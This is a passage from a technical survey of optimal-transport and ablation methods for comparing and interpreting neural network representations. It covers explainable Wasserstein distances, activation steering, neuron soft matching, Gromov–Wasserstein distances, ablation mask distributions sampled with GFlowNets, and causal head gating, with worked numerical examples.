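A Wasserstein distance between two sets of vectors is a single number and doesn't show which units differ. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, divide it among the features. They find the optimal coupling, hold it fixed, split the distance among the pairs of points that it connects and then split each pair's share among the features. With p = 2 and Euclidean distance, feature i receives

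$$R_i=W_2\cdot\frac{\sum_{k,l}\pi_{kl}\,(x_{ki}-y_{li})^2}{\sum_{k,l}\pi_{kl}\,\|x_k-y_l\|^2},$$

and the contributions of all the features add up to the distance.

To check this against a known answer, Naumann and colleagues used images of the same tissue patches with two different stains. They passed 5,000 patches through each of three pathology networks and compared the contributions with those from the true pairing of patches. The cosine similarity was 0.99 to 1.00, whereas using only the difference in means gave 0.77 to 0.96. But on household electricity data, where the task was to find which variables had changed between two times of day, the method scored 0.83 to 0.88, while giving every variable the same contribution scored 0.84 to 0.94.

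The method can attribute the calculated distance correctly and still misidentify the units in which the network changed its vectors, because it relies on the optimal pairing rather than the network's actual moves. For the three animals, every move in the optimal pairing increases only the second unit's activation, so the method attributes the whole distance to that unit. But in the network's actual moves, the first unit accounts for 8/11 of the squared movement.

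Each feature's contribution to the distance can also help choose which features to remove. Naumann and colleagues used features from six image networks to classify pictures from one source, such as online shops, using labelled examples from another, such as webcams. Classification became more accurate when they removed the features that contributed most to the distance between sources, relative to each feature's overall spread, so those features had been hurting transfer to the new source. This test changed the inputs to a separate classifier, not the computation inside the networks.

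### Using transport maps to change the output

A transport plan can also be used to change activations. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) collect activations for two kinds of text, such as toxic and non-toxic, and shift activations of the first kind towards the second while the model is running. A full map in thousands of dimensions would take a lot of computation to run and would be hard to estimate from a few hundred sentences, so they fit a separate linear function for each unit.

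For one unit, Rodríguez and colleagues sort its n activations on each of two kinds of text, such as toxic and non-toxic, and pair them in order, which is the optimal plan in one dimension. They then fit T(a) = ωa + β to the pairs. If the toxic activations are 1, 2 and 3 and the non-toxic ones are 2, 4 and 6, the fit gives T(a) = 2a. Many earlier steering methods only add the difference in means, which is 2 here. That would produce 3, 4 and 5, which have the right mean but half the spread. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the spread does differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B.

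A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each activation a moves toward its transported value T(a), giving (1 − λ)a + λT(a). Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so the maps are fitted in order, and the model is run again after each layer. To reduce toxicity, the method moves only activations within the range seen in the toxic sentences, because the fitted line is unreliable outside it.

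In tests on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the method reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 7.5 in Gemma2-2B and 4.3 in Llama3-8B, according to a separate classifier. It had little effect on text prediction or on a broad test of knowledge. The method can also introduce topics. With maps for football, a story that began "Once upon a time" was about an old man in the forest at λ = 0, a woman who loved playing soccer at λ = 0.5, and the history of the game at λ = 1.

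These results show that moving activations from one distribution towards another can change what a model writes, which no distance between layers or classes can establish by itself. They don't identify which units were responsible, because the method changes many at once. Fitting each unit separately also ignores how units vary together. Suppose two units are each on half the time in both toxic and non-toxic text, but they turn on together in toxic text and never at the same time in non-toxic text. Rodríguez and colleagues' maps would leave both units unchanged, because each unit's own distribution is the same in both kinds of text.

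## Comparing two networks by matching their neurons

The transport distances in the previous section require shared coordinates, which two separately trained networks don't have. The response profiles of Khosla and Williams provide them, because each stimulus is a shared axis. A transport plan can then match the neurons of one network to those of the other.

### Two neurons against three

In the four-animal example, unit A responds to the cat and the dog, and unit B only to the dog. Suppose a second network has three units, C, D and E. C has the same profile as A, D has the same profile as B, and E responds fully to the dog and half as strongly to the cat. The table gives the squared distances between profiles.

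| | C (1, 1, 0, 0) | D (0, 1, 0, 0) | E (0.5, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

A and B each have a weight of 1/2, while C, D and E each need 1/3. If all of A's weight went to C, C would receive too much and E too little. The optimal plan sends 1/3 from A to C, 1/3 from B to D, and the remaining 1/6 from each to E. Only the weight sent to E adds to the squared distance, which is 2 × 1/6 × 0.25 = 1/12, so the distance is 0.29.

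### The soft matching distance

For two networks with N neurons each, one can simply look for the best one-to-one matching. With xᵢ and yⱼ for the neurons' profiles and σ for a matching, the squared distance is

$$d(X,Y)^2=\min_{\sigma}\sum_i \|x_i-y_{\sigma(i)}\|^2 .$$

There are N! matchings, too many to try one by one. Khosla and Williams therefore allow each neuron to split its mass, which turns the search into a linear program. Splitting doesn't lower the minimum cost when both networks have the same number of neurons, because a linear cost reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of allowed plans. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that these corners are exactly the one-to-one matchings.

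Once splitting is allowed, the networks no longer need to be the same size. The soft matching distance is

$$d_T(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2},$$

where row i of P sums to 1/N_x and column j to 1/N_y. This is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of profiles. For networks of equal size it equals the one-to-one distance divided by √N.

As a Wasserstein distance, it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. It is zero when both networks have the same profiles in the same proportions, so a network that contains every neuron twice is at distance zero from the original.

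Many researchers prefer a correlation score. They centre each profile and scale it to length 1, so the inner product of two profiles is their correlation. The plan that minimises the distance then also maximises the average correlation. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) interprets the plan as a joint probability distribution over pairs of neurons, and the score as the expected correlation of a pair drawn from it. The score can be negative, although Khosla and Williams describe it as lying between 0 and 1. For example, two networks with one neuron each and opposite profiles score −1.

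A simpler score pairs each neuron with its most similar partner, even if other neurons have the same partner. This makes wide layers look similar to almost anything. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, X's neurons are uncorrelated with Y's, and Z contains copies of all six. The simpler score is 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, but 0 from X to Y. Soft matching gives 0.5 for X and Z, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in X.

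Neurons can match by chance when there are few stimuli. With four stimuli and binary units, only 16 profiles are possible, so any two wide layers will contain many identical ones. It is therefore safer to find the plan on some stimuli and compute the score on others, as the two larger studies below do.

### Measures that ignore rotation

Most popular measures compare how two networks arrange the same stimuli, regardless of which neurons produce the arrangement. Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating or reflecting one network's activation space to fit the other's as closely as possible. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the inner products between the networks' responses to stimuli, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two networks' tables of dissimilarities between stimuli.

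For example, one unit might respond only to the two mammals, with profile (1, 1, 0, 0), and another only to the two birds, with profile (0, 0, 1, 1). Rotating this space by 45 degrees gives the profiles (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71). The rotation doesn't change the distances between animals, so the Procrustes distance is zero, but the soft matching distance is 1.08, which is large for profiles of length 1.41.

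Khosla and Williams used this sensitivity to test whether separately trained networks develop similar neurons or only similar geometry. They took pairs of image classifiers, gradually rotated the activation space of one, and recomputed the correlation score. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, whereas rotation would make no difference on average if the original axes were arbitrary. This held for networks with different starting weights, different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and different training images (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100). One likely reason is that functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from other directions.

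The result shows that the networks' neurons are more alike than they would be under a random choice of axes, but most neurons may still lack a close counterpart. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the neurons match perfectly and half not at all, or that every neuron has a moderately similar partner.

A low score is also ambiguous. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by having each neuron respond to several features, which is called superposition. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two models in superposition may contain the same features but arrange them differently across their neurons. Soft matching would count this as a difference, as it did for the rotated mammal and bird units.

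### Matching layers and neurons together

To compare whole networks, researchers usually find the best partner for each layer separately. Several layers may then share one partner while others have none, and the result depends on which network they start from. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, apply optimal transport twice:

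1. For every pair of layers, find the best soft matching of neurons, with one minus the correlation as the cost. This gives one total cost per pair of layers.
2. Treat each layer as a point and these totals as the costs of moving between layers. With L layers in one network and M in the other, each layer has a weight of 1/L or 1/M.

If one network had two layers and the other had three, the layers would split their mass as the neurons did in the example above. To score the match, Shah and Khosla predict each neuron's activations from those of its partners in the other network, weighted by both plans, and correlate the predictions with the real activations on held-out inputs.

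They tested the method on language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using the average token vector in each layer for 2,552 prompts. In the table, "shuffled" means they kept the neuron matchings but randomly reassigned the layers. The last column uses linear regression instead of transport to predict each layer from its best single partner.

| Models | Multi-level | Shuffled | Best layer, chosen separately | Linear regression |
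|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.737 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.694 |
| Llama 1B, Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3B, Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.784 |

Multi-level transport scores better than separate matching in every row. Shah and Khosla attribute this to global consistency and to spreading a layer over several partners. The spreading seems to matter more. Assigning layers at random (the shuffled column) worsened the score by only 0.01 to 0.05, and in four of the six pairs the result was still better than with the best layer chosen separately. Keeping only the strongest partner of each layer worsened the score by 0.02 to 0.09. Much of the gain probably comes from averaging predictions over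 several layers, whichever layers they are.

The layer plans are more informative. They mostly matched early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones, although the method does not require this order. Shah and Khosla measure this ordering with a score that is 1 when all the mass lies on the diagonal. The language models scored 0.83 to 0.96, compared with about two thirds for a plan that spreads mass evenly over all layer pairs. Separate matching scored 0.59 to 0.93.

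Shah and Khosla also matched brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images, treating seven visual regions as layers and voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) as neurons. The choice of region mattered much more here. Prediction scores were 0.197 to 0.244, and shuffling the regions reduced them to between 0.109 and 0.135. Every region matched the same region in the other person. They report that separate matching doesn't recover this structure, but it scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the same diagonal measure. With seven regions, the score is 0.98 when one region matches its neighbour and the rest are correct.

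On ten pairs of image transformers, multi-level transport scored higher than separate matching on five and lower on the other five. In the worst case it scored 0.149 against 0.417. Shah and Khosla cite earlier evidence that a transformer's residual stream has no preferred axes, in which case matching single units is the wrong test. They therefore added a rotation for each pair of layers, which raised multi-level transport's scores from 0.15–0.59 to 0.58–0.85. Separate matching with rotation scored much lower (0.28–0.60), but it is a weak baseline because its diagonal score was 0.50 for all ten pairs, as it would be if every layer had matched the same first or last layer. With rotation, a good match no longer shows that individual units correspond.

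As a proof of concept, Shah and Khosla added a third level for training checkpoints. They compared 154 checkpoints from each of two Pythia-14M training runs with different random seeds, and the checkpoints matched in roughly chronological order.

### Gromov–Wasserstein distance

Soft matching needs the same stimuli for both networks. If one network processes images and the other processes text, there may be no common stimuli and no common axes, so the distance from a point in one set to a point in the other has no meaning. Distances within each set still do. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance, whose first formulation *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) credits to Sturm in 2006, looks for a coupling that preserves them:

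$$GW^2=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big|d_X(x_i,x_k)-d_Y(y_j,y_l)\big|^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}.$$

If the coupling matches xᵢ with yⱼ and xₖ with yₗ, the objective penalizes the difference between the distance from xᵢ to xₖ and the distance from yⱼ to yₗ. Some definitions include a constant factor or use a different power.

Suppose an image network places a cat and a dog 1 apart, the dog and a sparrow 4 apart, and the cat and the sparrow 5 apart. A text network produces three vectors, also at distances of 1, 4 and 5, but we don't know which word each one represents. Only one matching preserves all three distances, so the method recovers the words. Now suppose that the sparrow is 4 from both the cat and the dog in both networks. Swapping the cat and the dog also preserves every distance, so two matchings fit perfectly. The distance between the two sets is correctly zero, because they have the same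 shape, but we can't tell which vector represents the cat and which represents the dog.

Real activation sets are rarely exactly symmetric, but they can be close enough that noise determines which of two matchings has the lower cost. The calculation is also harder than ordinary transport. The cost contains products of coupling entries, so a solver can stop at a plan that no small change improves even though a better plan exists.

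Researchers have used the distance where direct comparison isn't possible. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) compares layers of different widths. *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2026) compares image encoders with language models. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares language-model layers with brain responses.

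In a small pilot, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) computed the distance between layers of language models from 256 text passages. The distance grew with the number of layers between them and was low where CKA was high. That agreement is reassuring, but both measures ignore rotation and depend on the same distances between passages. Because both layers received the same passages, a stricter test could be to check how often the coupling matches a passage with itself.

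### Which measures separate model families

Choosing a measure is harder because researchers don't know which networks should count as similar. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) use the way a network was built as a stand-in. This is one of several tests of similarity measures against known differences. They took 35 image models, all trained on the same ImageNet data, and grouped them into families by architecture and by whether their training used labels. By this criterion, a good measure gives higher similarity within a family than between families.

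The separation, d′, is the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between families, divided by a typical standard deviation of the two. The table gives the results for the models' second-to-last layers. PWCCA and SVCCA are versions of canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of neurons in each network that correlate most strongly with each other.

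| Measure | Allowed adjustment | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | none | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | none | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | matching of neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | any linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | linear maps of both networks | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | linear maps of both, after dropping minor directions | 1.02 |

The more freely a measure can adjust one network to fit another, the worse it separates the families. RSA and CKA do slightly better than soft matching even though they don't compare individual neurons, so single-neuron responses aren't needed to tell these families apart.

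A measure isn't wrong just because it separates network families weakly. Linear regression may score low because networks from different families contain much of the same linearly accessible information. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it open. A measure that separates families sharply could give the wrong answer about whether two networks make the same information available to a linear classifier.

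Wu and colleagues also combined all seven measures using similarity network fusion, a method from genomics. It turns each measure's results into a graph of models, then repeatedly updates each graph using the others and each model's five nearest neighbours. The fused similarities had a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. Simple averaging did much worse, but it isn't a complete control because repeated smoothing over neighbours could sharpen clusters by itself. Applying the same smoothing to RSA alone would show how much the other measures add.

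The fused similarities grouped together all the models trained without labels, both convolutional networks and transformers. These models clustered differently when Wu and colleagues used CIFAR10 images instead of ImageNet, so the grouping depends partly on the images.

### Representations that are distributions by construction

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder maps each input to a distribution, usually a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the input. The network draws a random vector from this distribution, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that vector. Because this sampling is part of the network, the mutual information between input and representation is well defined without the bins or added noise that deterministic networks needed.

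Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, compare two such encoders by the information they share. Let U and V be random draws from the two encoders for the same input. I(U;V) measures the shared information, but it needs a scale. Dividing by the entropies wouldn't work, because they include randomness that says nothing about the input. Murphy and colleagues instead use U′, a second independent draw from the first encoder for the same input, and V′, its equivalent for the second:

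$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{I(U;U')\,I(V;V')}},\qquad \mathrm{VI}=I(U;U')+I(V;V')-2I(U;V).$$

Two identical encoders have a normalised mutual information (NMI) of 1 and a variation of information (VI) of 0, however noisy they are.

Suppose U gives the class of each of the four animals (mammal or bird) and W gives its size (small for the cat and the sparrow, large for the dog and the eagle). V gives one of these two facts, chosen at random each time. Each representation has 1 bit of information about the animal. Two draws from V share 0.5 bits, because they give different facts half the time. U and V also share 0.5 bits, so their NMI is 0.5/√(1 × 0.5) = 0.71 and their VI is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits.

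The VI between V and W is also 0.5 bits, but the VI between U and W is 2 bits. This is more than the 1-bit sum of the other two, so it violates the triangle inequality. Murphy and colleagues give a case with the same values to show that their VI, unlike the original version for fixed clusters, is not a true distance.

For a fast estimate, they compute how much the distributions for each pair of inputs overlap. The overlap, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never coincide. With N inputs and overlaps BCᵢⱼ,

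$$I(X;U)\;\ge\;-\frac1N\sum_i\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_j BC_{ij}\Big).$$

Multiplying the overlaps of two draws pair by pair gives an estimate of the information they carry together. This estimate can't exceed log N, the same limit as for counted patterns, so Murphy and colleagues use it for single dimensions and a slower sampling method for whole representations.

They applied NMI to sets of 50 autoencoders with ten dimensions each, comparing every dimension of every model with every other. The models were β-VAEs, in which β sets how strongly training penalises information about the input. On images of simple shapes, only dimensions encoding size recurred across models when β was 4. With a β of 16, horizontal position, vertical position and size all recurred. On images of cars, the models repeatedly learned the same seven pieces of information, but these didn't correspond to the dataset's labels.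 Three of them mixed the camera angle with properties of the car. A test for the labelled factors alone would have missed this consistency.

High similarity between whole representations can be trivial. Most of the car models gave nearly all of the roughly 18,000 images clearly separate distributions. Any two representations that separate every image contain the same information about which image was the input, however differently they arrange the images. NMI and VI don't measure how easy that information is to extract, so two encoders can have an NMI close to 1 even if a linear classifier succeeds on one and fails on the other.

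### Shared responses and shared computation

A close match between neurons shows that two networks respond alike to the stimuli tested. A unit that detects mammals and a unit that detects fur respond identically to a cat, a dog, a sparrow and an eagle, but differently to a dolphin. Adding stimuli chosen to distinguish such units makes a match more convincing than adding more stimuli to which they respond identically.

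Two networks can match perfectly on all possible stimuli and still use their neurons differently. Suppose two networks both contain units A and B from the four-animal example. One uses A as its output and detects mammals, while the other uses B and detects dogs. Their soft matching distance is zero, but they give different answers for a cat.

Two networks can compute the same function even if their neurons match poorly. If one network's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, and the next layer's weights are rotated to compensate, the outputs are identical. Doubling one unit's activations and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling increases the soft matching distance but doesn't change the correlation score.

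*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, supplements Gromov–Wasserstein distances with a measure of which neurons affect the output. For each neuron in a digit classifier, it multiplies the activation by the absolute slope of a digit's output score with respect to that activation. In the two networks above, this product would be zero for B in the mammal detector and for A in the dog detector, which reveals the difference that soft matching misses. But a slope describes only the effect of small changes. A more direct test would replace a neuron's activations with values predicted from its partner in the other network and check whether the output stays the same.

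## Turning a task vector into a distribution over ablation masks

A unit can be active without affecting what the network does, either because its outgoing weights are zero, as in the earlier example about probes, or because another unit performs the same function. The ablation mask distribution (AMD) of Nam and colleagues is meant to separate the units the network needs to perform a task from those that are only active during it.

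### The test model

The animal network from the first section is the Integrated Semantics and Control (ISC) model, which Giallanza and colleagues published in 2024 as a model of how people use concepts in different contexts. It learns from human ratings covering 350 animals and 2,896 features. The features are grouped into 36 classes, and each class is a task.

The animal input passes through a layer of 64 units. Another layer of 64 units combines the result with the 24-unit task vector, and the output layer has one unit per feature. Every layer uses the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Nam and colleagues trained ten copies of this network.

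They also trained it on a null task, in which the task vector is all zeros and the correct answer is to mark no features. A mask of 24 zeros therefore turns any task into the null task.

To score a mask, they multiply the task vector by it, run all 350 animals through the network and count every output above 0.5 as a marked feature. This gives 350 × 2,896 = 1,013,600 predictions. Most of the correct answers are negative, so a network that marked nothing would have high plain accuracy. Nam and colleagues instead use

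$$p=\sqrt{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}},$$

where sensitivity is the share of true features that the network marks, and specificity is the share of false features that it leaves unmarked. A network that marks nothing has a sensitivity of 0, so its score is 0. One that marks 81% of the true features and no false ones scores 0.9.

### From accuracy to probability

Each mask m gets a weight equal to its odds, p/(1 − p), and dividing by the sum over all masks gives the AMD:

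$$P(m\mid \text{task, correct})=\frac{p_m/(1-p_m)}{\sum_{m'}p_{m'}/(1-p_{m'})}.$$

The table shows this calculation for two invented tasks. In the first, only unit 1 matters, and accuracy is 0.95 with it and 0.5 without it. In the second, either unit is enough.

| Mask | Accuracy, unit 1 needed | Odds | Probability | Accuracy, either enough | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.328 |
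| 10 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.328 |
| 01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.328 |
| 00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.017 |

In the first task, unit 1 is on with probability 0.95. Unit 2 makes no difference to the task, so it is on with probability 0.5. A unit that interfered with the task would be on less than half the time.

The second task shows why a distribution over whole masks is useful. Removing either unit alone leaves accuracy at 0.95, so a researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the AMD, each unit is on with probability 0.655. If the units were independent, both would be off with probability 0.345² = 0.119, but the AMD gives this mask a probability of only 0.017. This dependence shows that the network needs at least one of the two units for the task.

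### Why odds and not plain accuracy

Under the usual form of Bayes' rule, with every mask equally likely beforehand, a mask's probability would be proportional to p itself. The four masks in the first example would get probabilities of 0.328, 0.328, 0.172 and 0.172. A mask that preserves the task would be less than twice as likely as one that ruins it. Nam and colleagues consider such a distribution too flat to be useful.

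The problem gets worse as the number of necessary units grows, because fewer masks leave all of them on. Suppose a task needs k particular units, and accuracy is 0.95 when they are all on and drops to the same low value when any of them is off. The table shows how much of the probability goes to masks that leave all k units on.

| Units needed | Plain accuracy, failure at 0.5 | Odds, failure at 0.5 | Plain accuracy, failure at 0.01 | Odds, failure at 0.01 |
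|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 38% | 75% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 65% |

Using odds helps in every case, but with ten necessary units and a failure level of 0.5, over 98% of the probability still goes to masks that fail. The AMD is therefore useful only if failing masks score close to zero. In the ISC model, the null task and the geometric mean make this likely, but scores on a multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25% or 50% accuracy, would need rescaling first.

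Nam and colleagues also rejected a binomial likelihood, which treats the 1,013,600 predictions as independent trials. If a mask's weight is the probability of getting every trial right, a mask with 95.0% accuracy gets about 10^463 times the weight of one with 94.9%. Almost all the probability goes to the few best masks, so the distribution no longer distinguishes slight damage from complete failure. The predictions aren't independent anyway, since related animals share many features.

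They support the choice of odds with two comparisons. The entropy of a task's AMD tracked how early the network began to learn the task with odds, but not with plain accuracy. The Wasserstein distances between different tasks' AMDs also agreed better with the cosine similarity of the task vectors, with a correlation of 0.89 for odds and 0.66 for plain accuracy. These comparisons show that the weighting matters, but because they helped to justify the choice of odds, they are weak evidence that the finished method is right.

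A perfect score would make the odds infinite, so Nam and colleagues smooth the two rates by adding one correct and one incorrect prediction to the counts. A network that misses all 98 true features then has a sensitivity of 1/100 and a score of about 0.1, while one that misses all 9,998 has a score of about 0.01. Failing masks therefore get about eleven times the odds in the smaller task, which makes that task's AMD flatter even if the network relies on its units in the same way in both tasks.

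### In what sense the distribution is Bayesian

With equal prior probabilities, the probability of a mask is proportional to p given success and to 1 − p given failure. The odds p/(1 − p) are the ratio of the two, and measure how much more typical a mask is of success than of failure. They are not a likelihood in the ordinary sense, although Nam and colleagues label them as one, because a value such as 19 can't be the probability of an event.

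The formula also has the form of a generalised Bayesian posterior, which multiplies the prior by the exponential of a score instead of by a likelihood. Here the score is log(p/(1 − p)). The data don't determine the scale of this score. Doubling it squares the odds, so the first two masks in the first example would each have probability 0.499 instead of 0.475.

Nam and colleagues justify using log-odds by noting that the sigmoid turns log-odds into probabilities, so the log-odds measure a mask's effect on the sigmoid's input. This is only an analogy, because the score p summarises about a million thresholded predictions and its log-odds are not the input to any unit.

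The AMD's probabilities describe which ablations the task survives. The paper interprets them as inferring which units the network most likely used, but the intact network always runs with every unit on, so there is no hidden mask to infer. The uniform prior turns off half the units on average, 12 out of 24, so the AMD mostly describes heavily damaged networks. A unit that matters in those networks may have a spare copy in the intact network, as each unit did in the second example.

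### Sampling masks with a GFlowNet

A layer of 24 units has 2²⁴ masks, or 16.8 million. Scoring them all on 350 animals takes 5.9 billion runs of the network per task. Nam and colleagues put the exact calculation at nearly 100 GPU-hours. Each additional unit doubles the time, so a layer of 34 units would take about 100,000 GPU-hours.

As a cheaper alternative they train a GFlowNet, a network that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object in proportion to a given weight. Here the objects are masks and the weights are their odds:

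1. The GFlowNet receives the current mask. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and outputs 49 numbers, 24 for the possible next steps, one for stopping and 24 for the steps that could have led to this mask.
2. It changes one entry of the mask or stops, with the probabilities that these numbers give. The mask at which it stops is the sample. During training, it picks the next step at random 5% of the time, so that it also explores masks it would otherwise neglect.
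3. A memory stores the first 167,772 masks that it explores, which is 1% of all masks.
4. Each training update draws 1,000 steps from this memory and adjusts the GFlowNet to bring its stopping frequencies closer to the odds.
5. After every 100 updates, the GFlowNet generates 250 new sequences.

In the first two-unit example, suppose every sequence starts at 11 and can only turn units off. The GFlowNet should stop immediately with probability 0.475, move to 10 with probability 0.5 and move to 01 with probability 0.025. From 10 it should stop with probability 0.95 and otherwise move to 00. From 01 it should always stop. Masks 11 and 10 then each have probability 0.475, and masks 01 and 00 each have probability 0.025, as in the table.

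Training doesn't need the sum over all masks, because a correct GFlowNet satisfies a condition that involves only two masks at a time. For every step from m to m′, with w for the odds,

$$\frac{w(m)\,P(m\to m')}{P(\text{stop}\mid m)}=\frac{w(m')\,P_{\text{back}}(m\mid m')}{P(\text{stop}\mid m')}.$$

P_back is the probability that a sequence now at m′ came from m. For the step from 11 to 10, the left side is 19 × 0.5/0.475 = 20 and the right side is 19 × 1/0.95 = 20. We can recover the missing sum of the four odds afterwards by dividing the starting mask's odds, 19, by the probability that the sequence stops there, 0.475, which gives 40.

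The approximation takes roughly 1% of the compute. Nam and colleagues compared it with the exact distributions and measured discrepancies, so the GFlowNet is not a drop-in replacement. Errors are expected because it has to generalise to the 99% of masks missing from its memory. The exact distribution would not be available for a larger layer, so researchers would need another check, such as scoring newly drawn masks and comparing their odds with how often the GFlowNet produces them.

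### What replaces an ablated unit

Setting a unit to zero is one way to remove it. Mean ablation replaces the unit's activation with its average over a set of inputs. Resampling replaces it with the unit's activation on another input, which *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) calls the donor. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these methods with replacing the activation with a constant chosen to reduce performance the least.

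The choice between zero and mean ablation can change which units count as necessary. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.9 for every task. Setting it to zero could ruin performance on all of them, because the next layer was trained with that constant input. Replacing it with its mean changes nothing, because the unit carries no information about which task to perform. Zero ablation measures how much the network needs the activation itself, while mean ablation measures how much it needs the activation to vary between tasks.

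The opposite error occurs with a unit that is off during the task. Ablating it multiplies zero by zero, which changes nothing, so the AMD treats the unit as irrelevant even though the task may depend on its being off. For example, raising it to an average of 0.5 could make the network mark the wrong features. The AMD also builds in some of the relation between activation and importance, because ablating a weakly active unit hardly changes the vector.

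A component in a language model may rarely or never output zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive. In the paper's experiments, which cut models down to the parts needed for one task, the models had to keep more parts to preserve performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

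The ISC model has less of this problem when a mask zeroes every activation, because training gave the all-zero vector a meaning. But most masks produce a mixture of trained activations and zeros that did not occur in training. A low score can therefore mean either that the mask removed something needed for the task or that the next layer responds badly to an unfamiliar vector.

Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results in practice. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed parts of five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and compared the losses in accuracy under the two methods. The losses had a correlation of 0.97 when they removed attention heads and whole feed-forward modules, and 0.80 to 0.86 for individual neurons at their main setting. An AMD concerns individual neurons, where the agreement is weaker. Nam and colleagues could repeat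 their exact calculation with mean values using the same amount of computation. Resampling would take more, since each mask would need an average over several donor tasks.

### The choice of units

An AMD also depends on how the network divides its computation among units. Replacing unit 1 in the first example with two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves the network's function unchanged. But if half the original signal is enough for the task, either copy will do, and one unit that was on with probability 0.95 becomes two that are each on with probability 0.655. Rotating the layer's activation space would also change the AMD, even if the next layer's weights compensated for it.

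Masks can also cover larger parts, such as whole attention heads, and Li and Subramani found that this changes the conclusions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect on the answer, then kept the parts selected in at least half the examples. With one of their two methods of estimating effects, these shared parts made up a median of 88.6% of each example's selection when the parts were attention heads and feed-forward modules, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

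Neurons were also much more task-specific than heads and modules. Removing a task's own heads and modules reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's, while removing its own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's. An AMD over heads might therefore find much the same necessary parts for every task, while an AMD over neurons might differ from one example to the next.

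### Causal head gating in language models

The exact method is infeasible for language models even if the units are whole heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablates single heads in a model with 144 heads, which would allow about 2 × 10⁴³ masks. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fitting one gate per head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates to improve next-token prediction on a task while the model's weights stay fixed.

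A gate near 1 can mean either that the head is necessary or that it makes no difference. The method therefore first fits the gates without pushing them towards 0 or 1, then continues fitting from that result twice, once with a slight push towards 1 (G⁺) and once with a slight push towards 0 (G⁻).

| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
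| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

Fitting takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters. In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about a quarter of the heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on syntax and common-sense tasks, compared with 52.6% on mathematics. Turning off the highest-scoring heads changed the probability of the correct text in the expected direction. This is mainly a check that the fitting worked, since the gates were fitted to the same quantity. Earlier methods had linked some heads to particular computations by copying activations between prompts, and these heads also had higher facilitation scores than the others.

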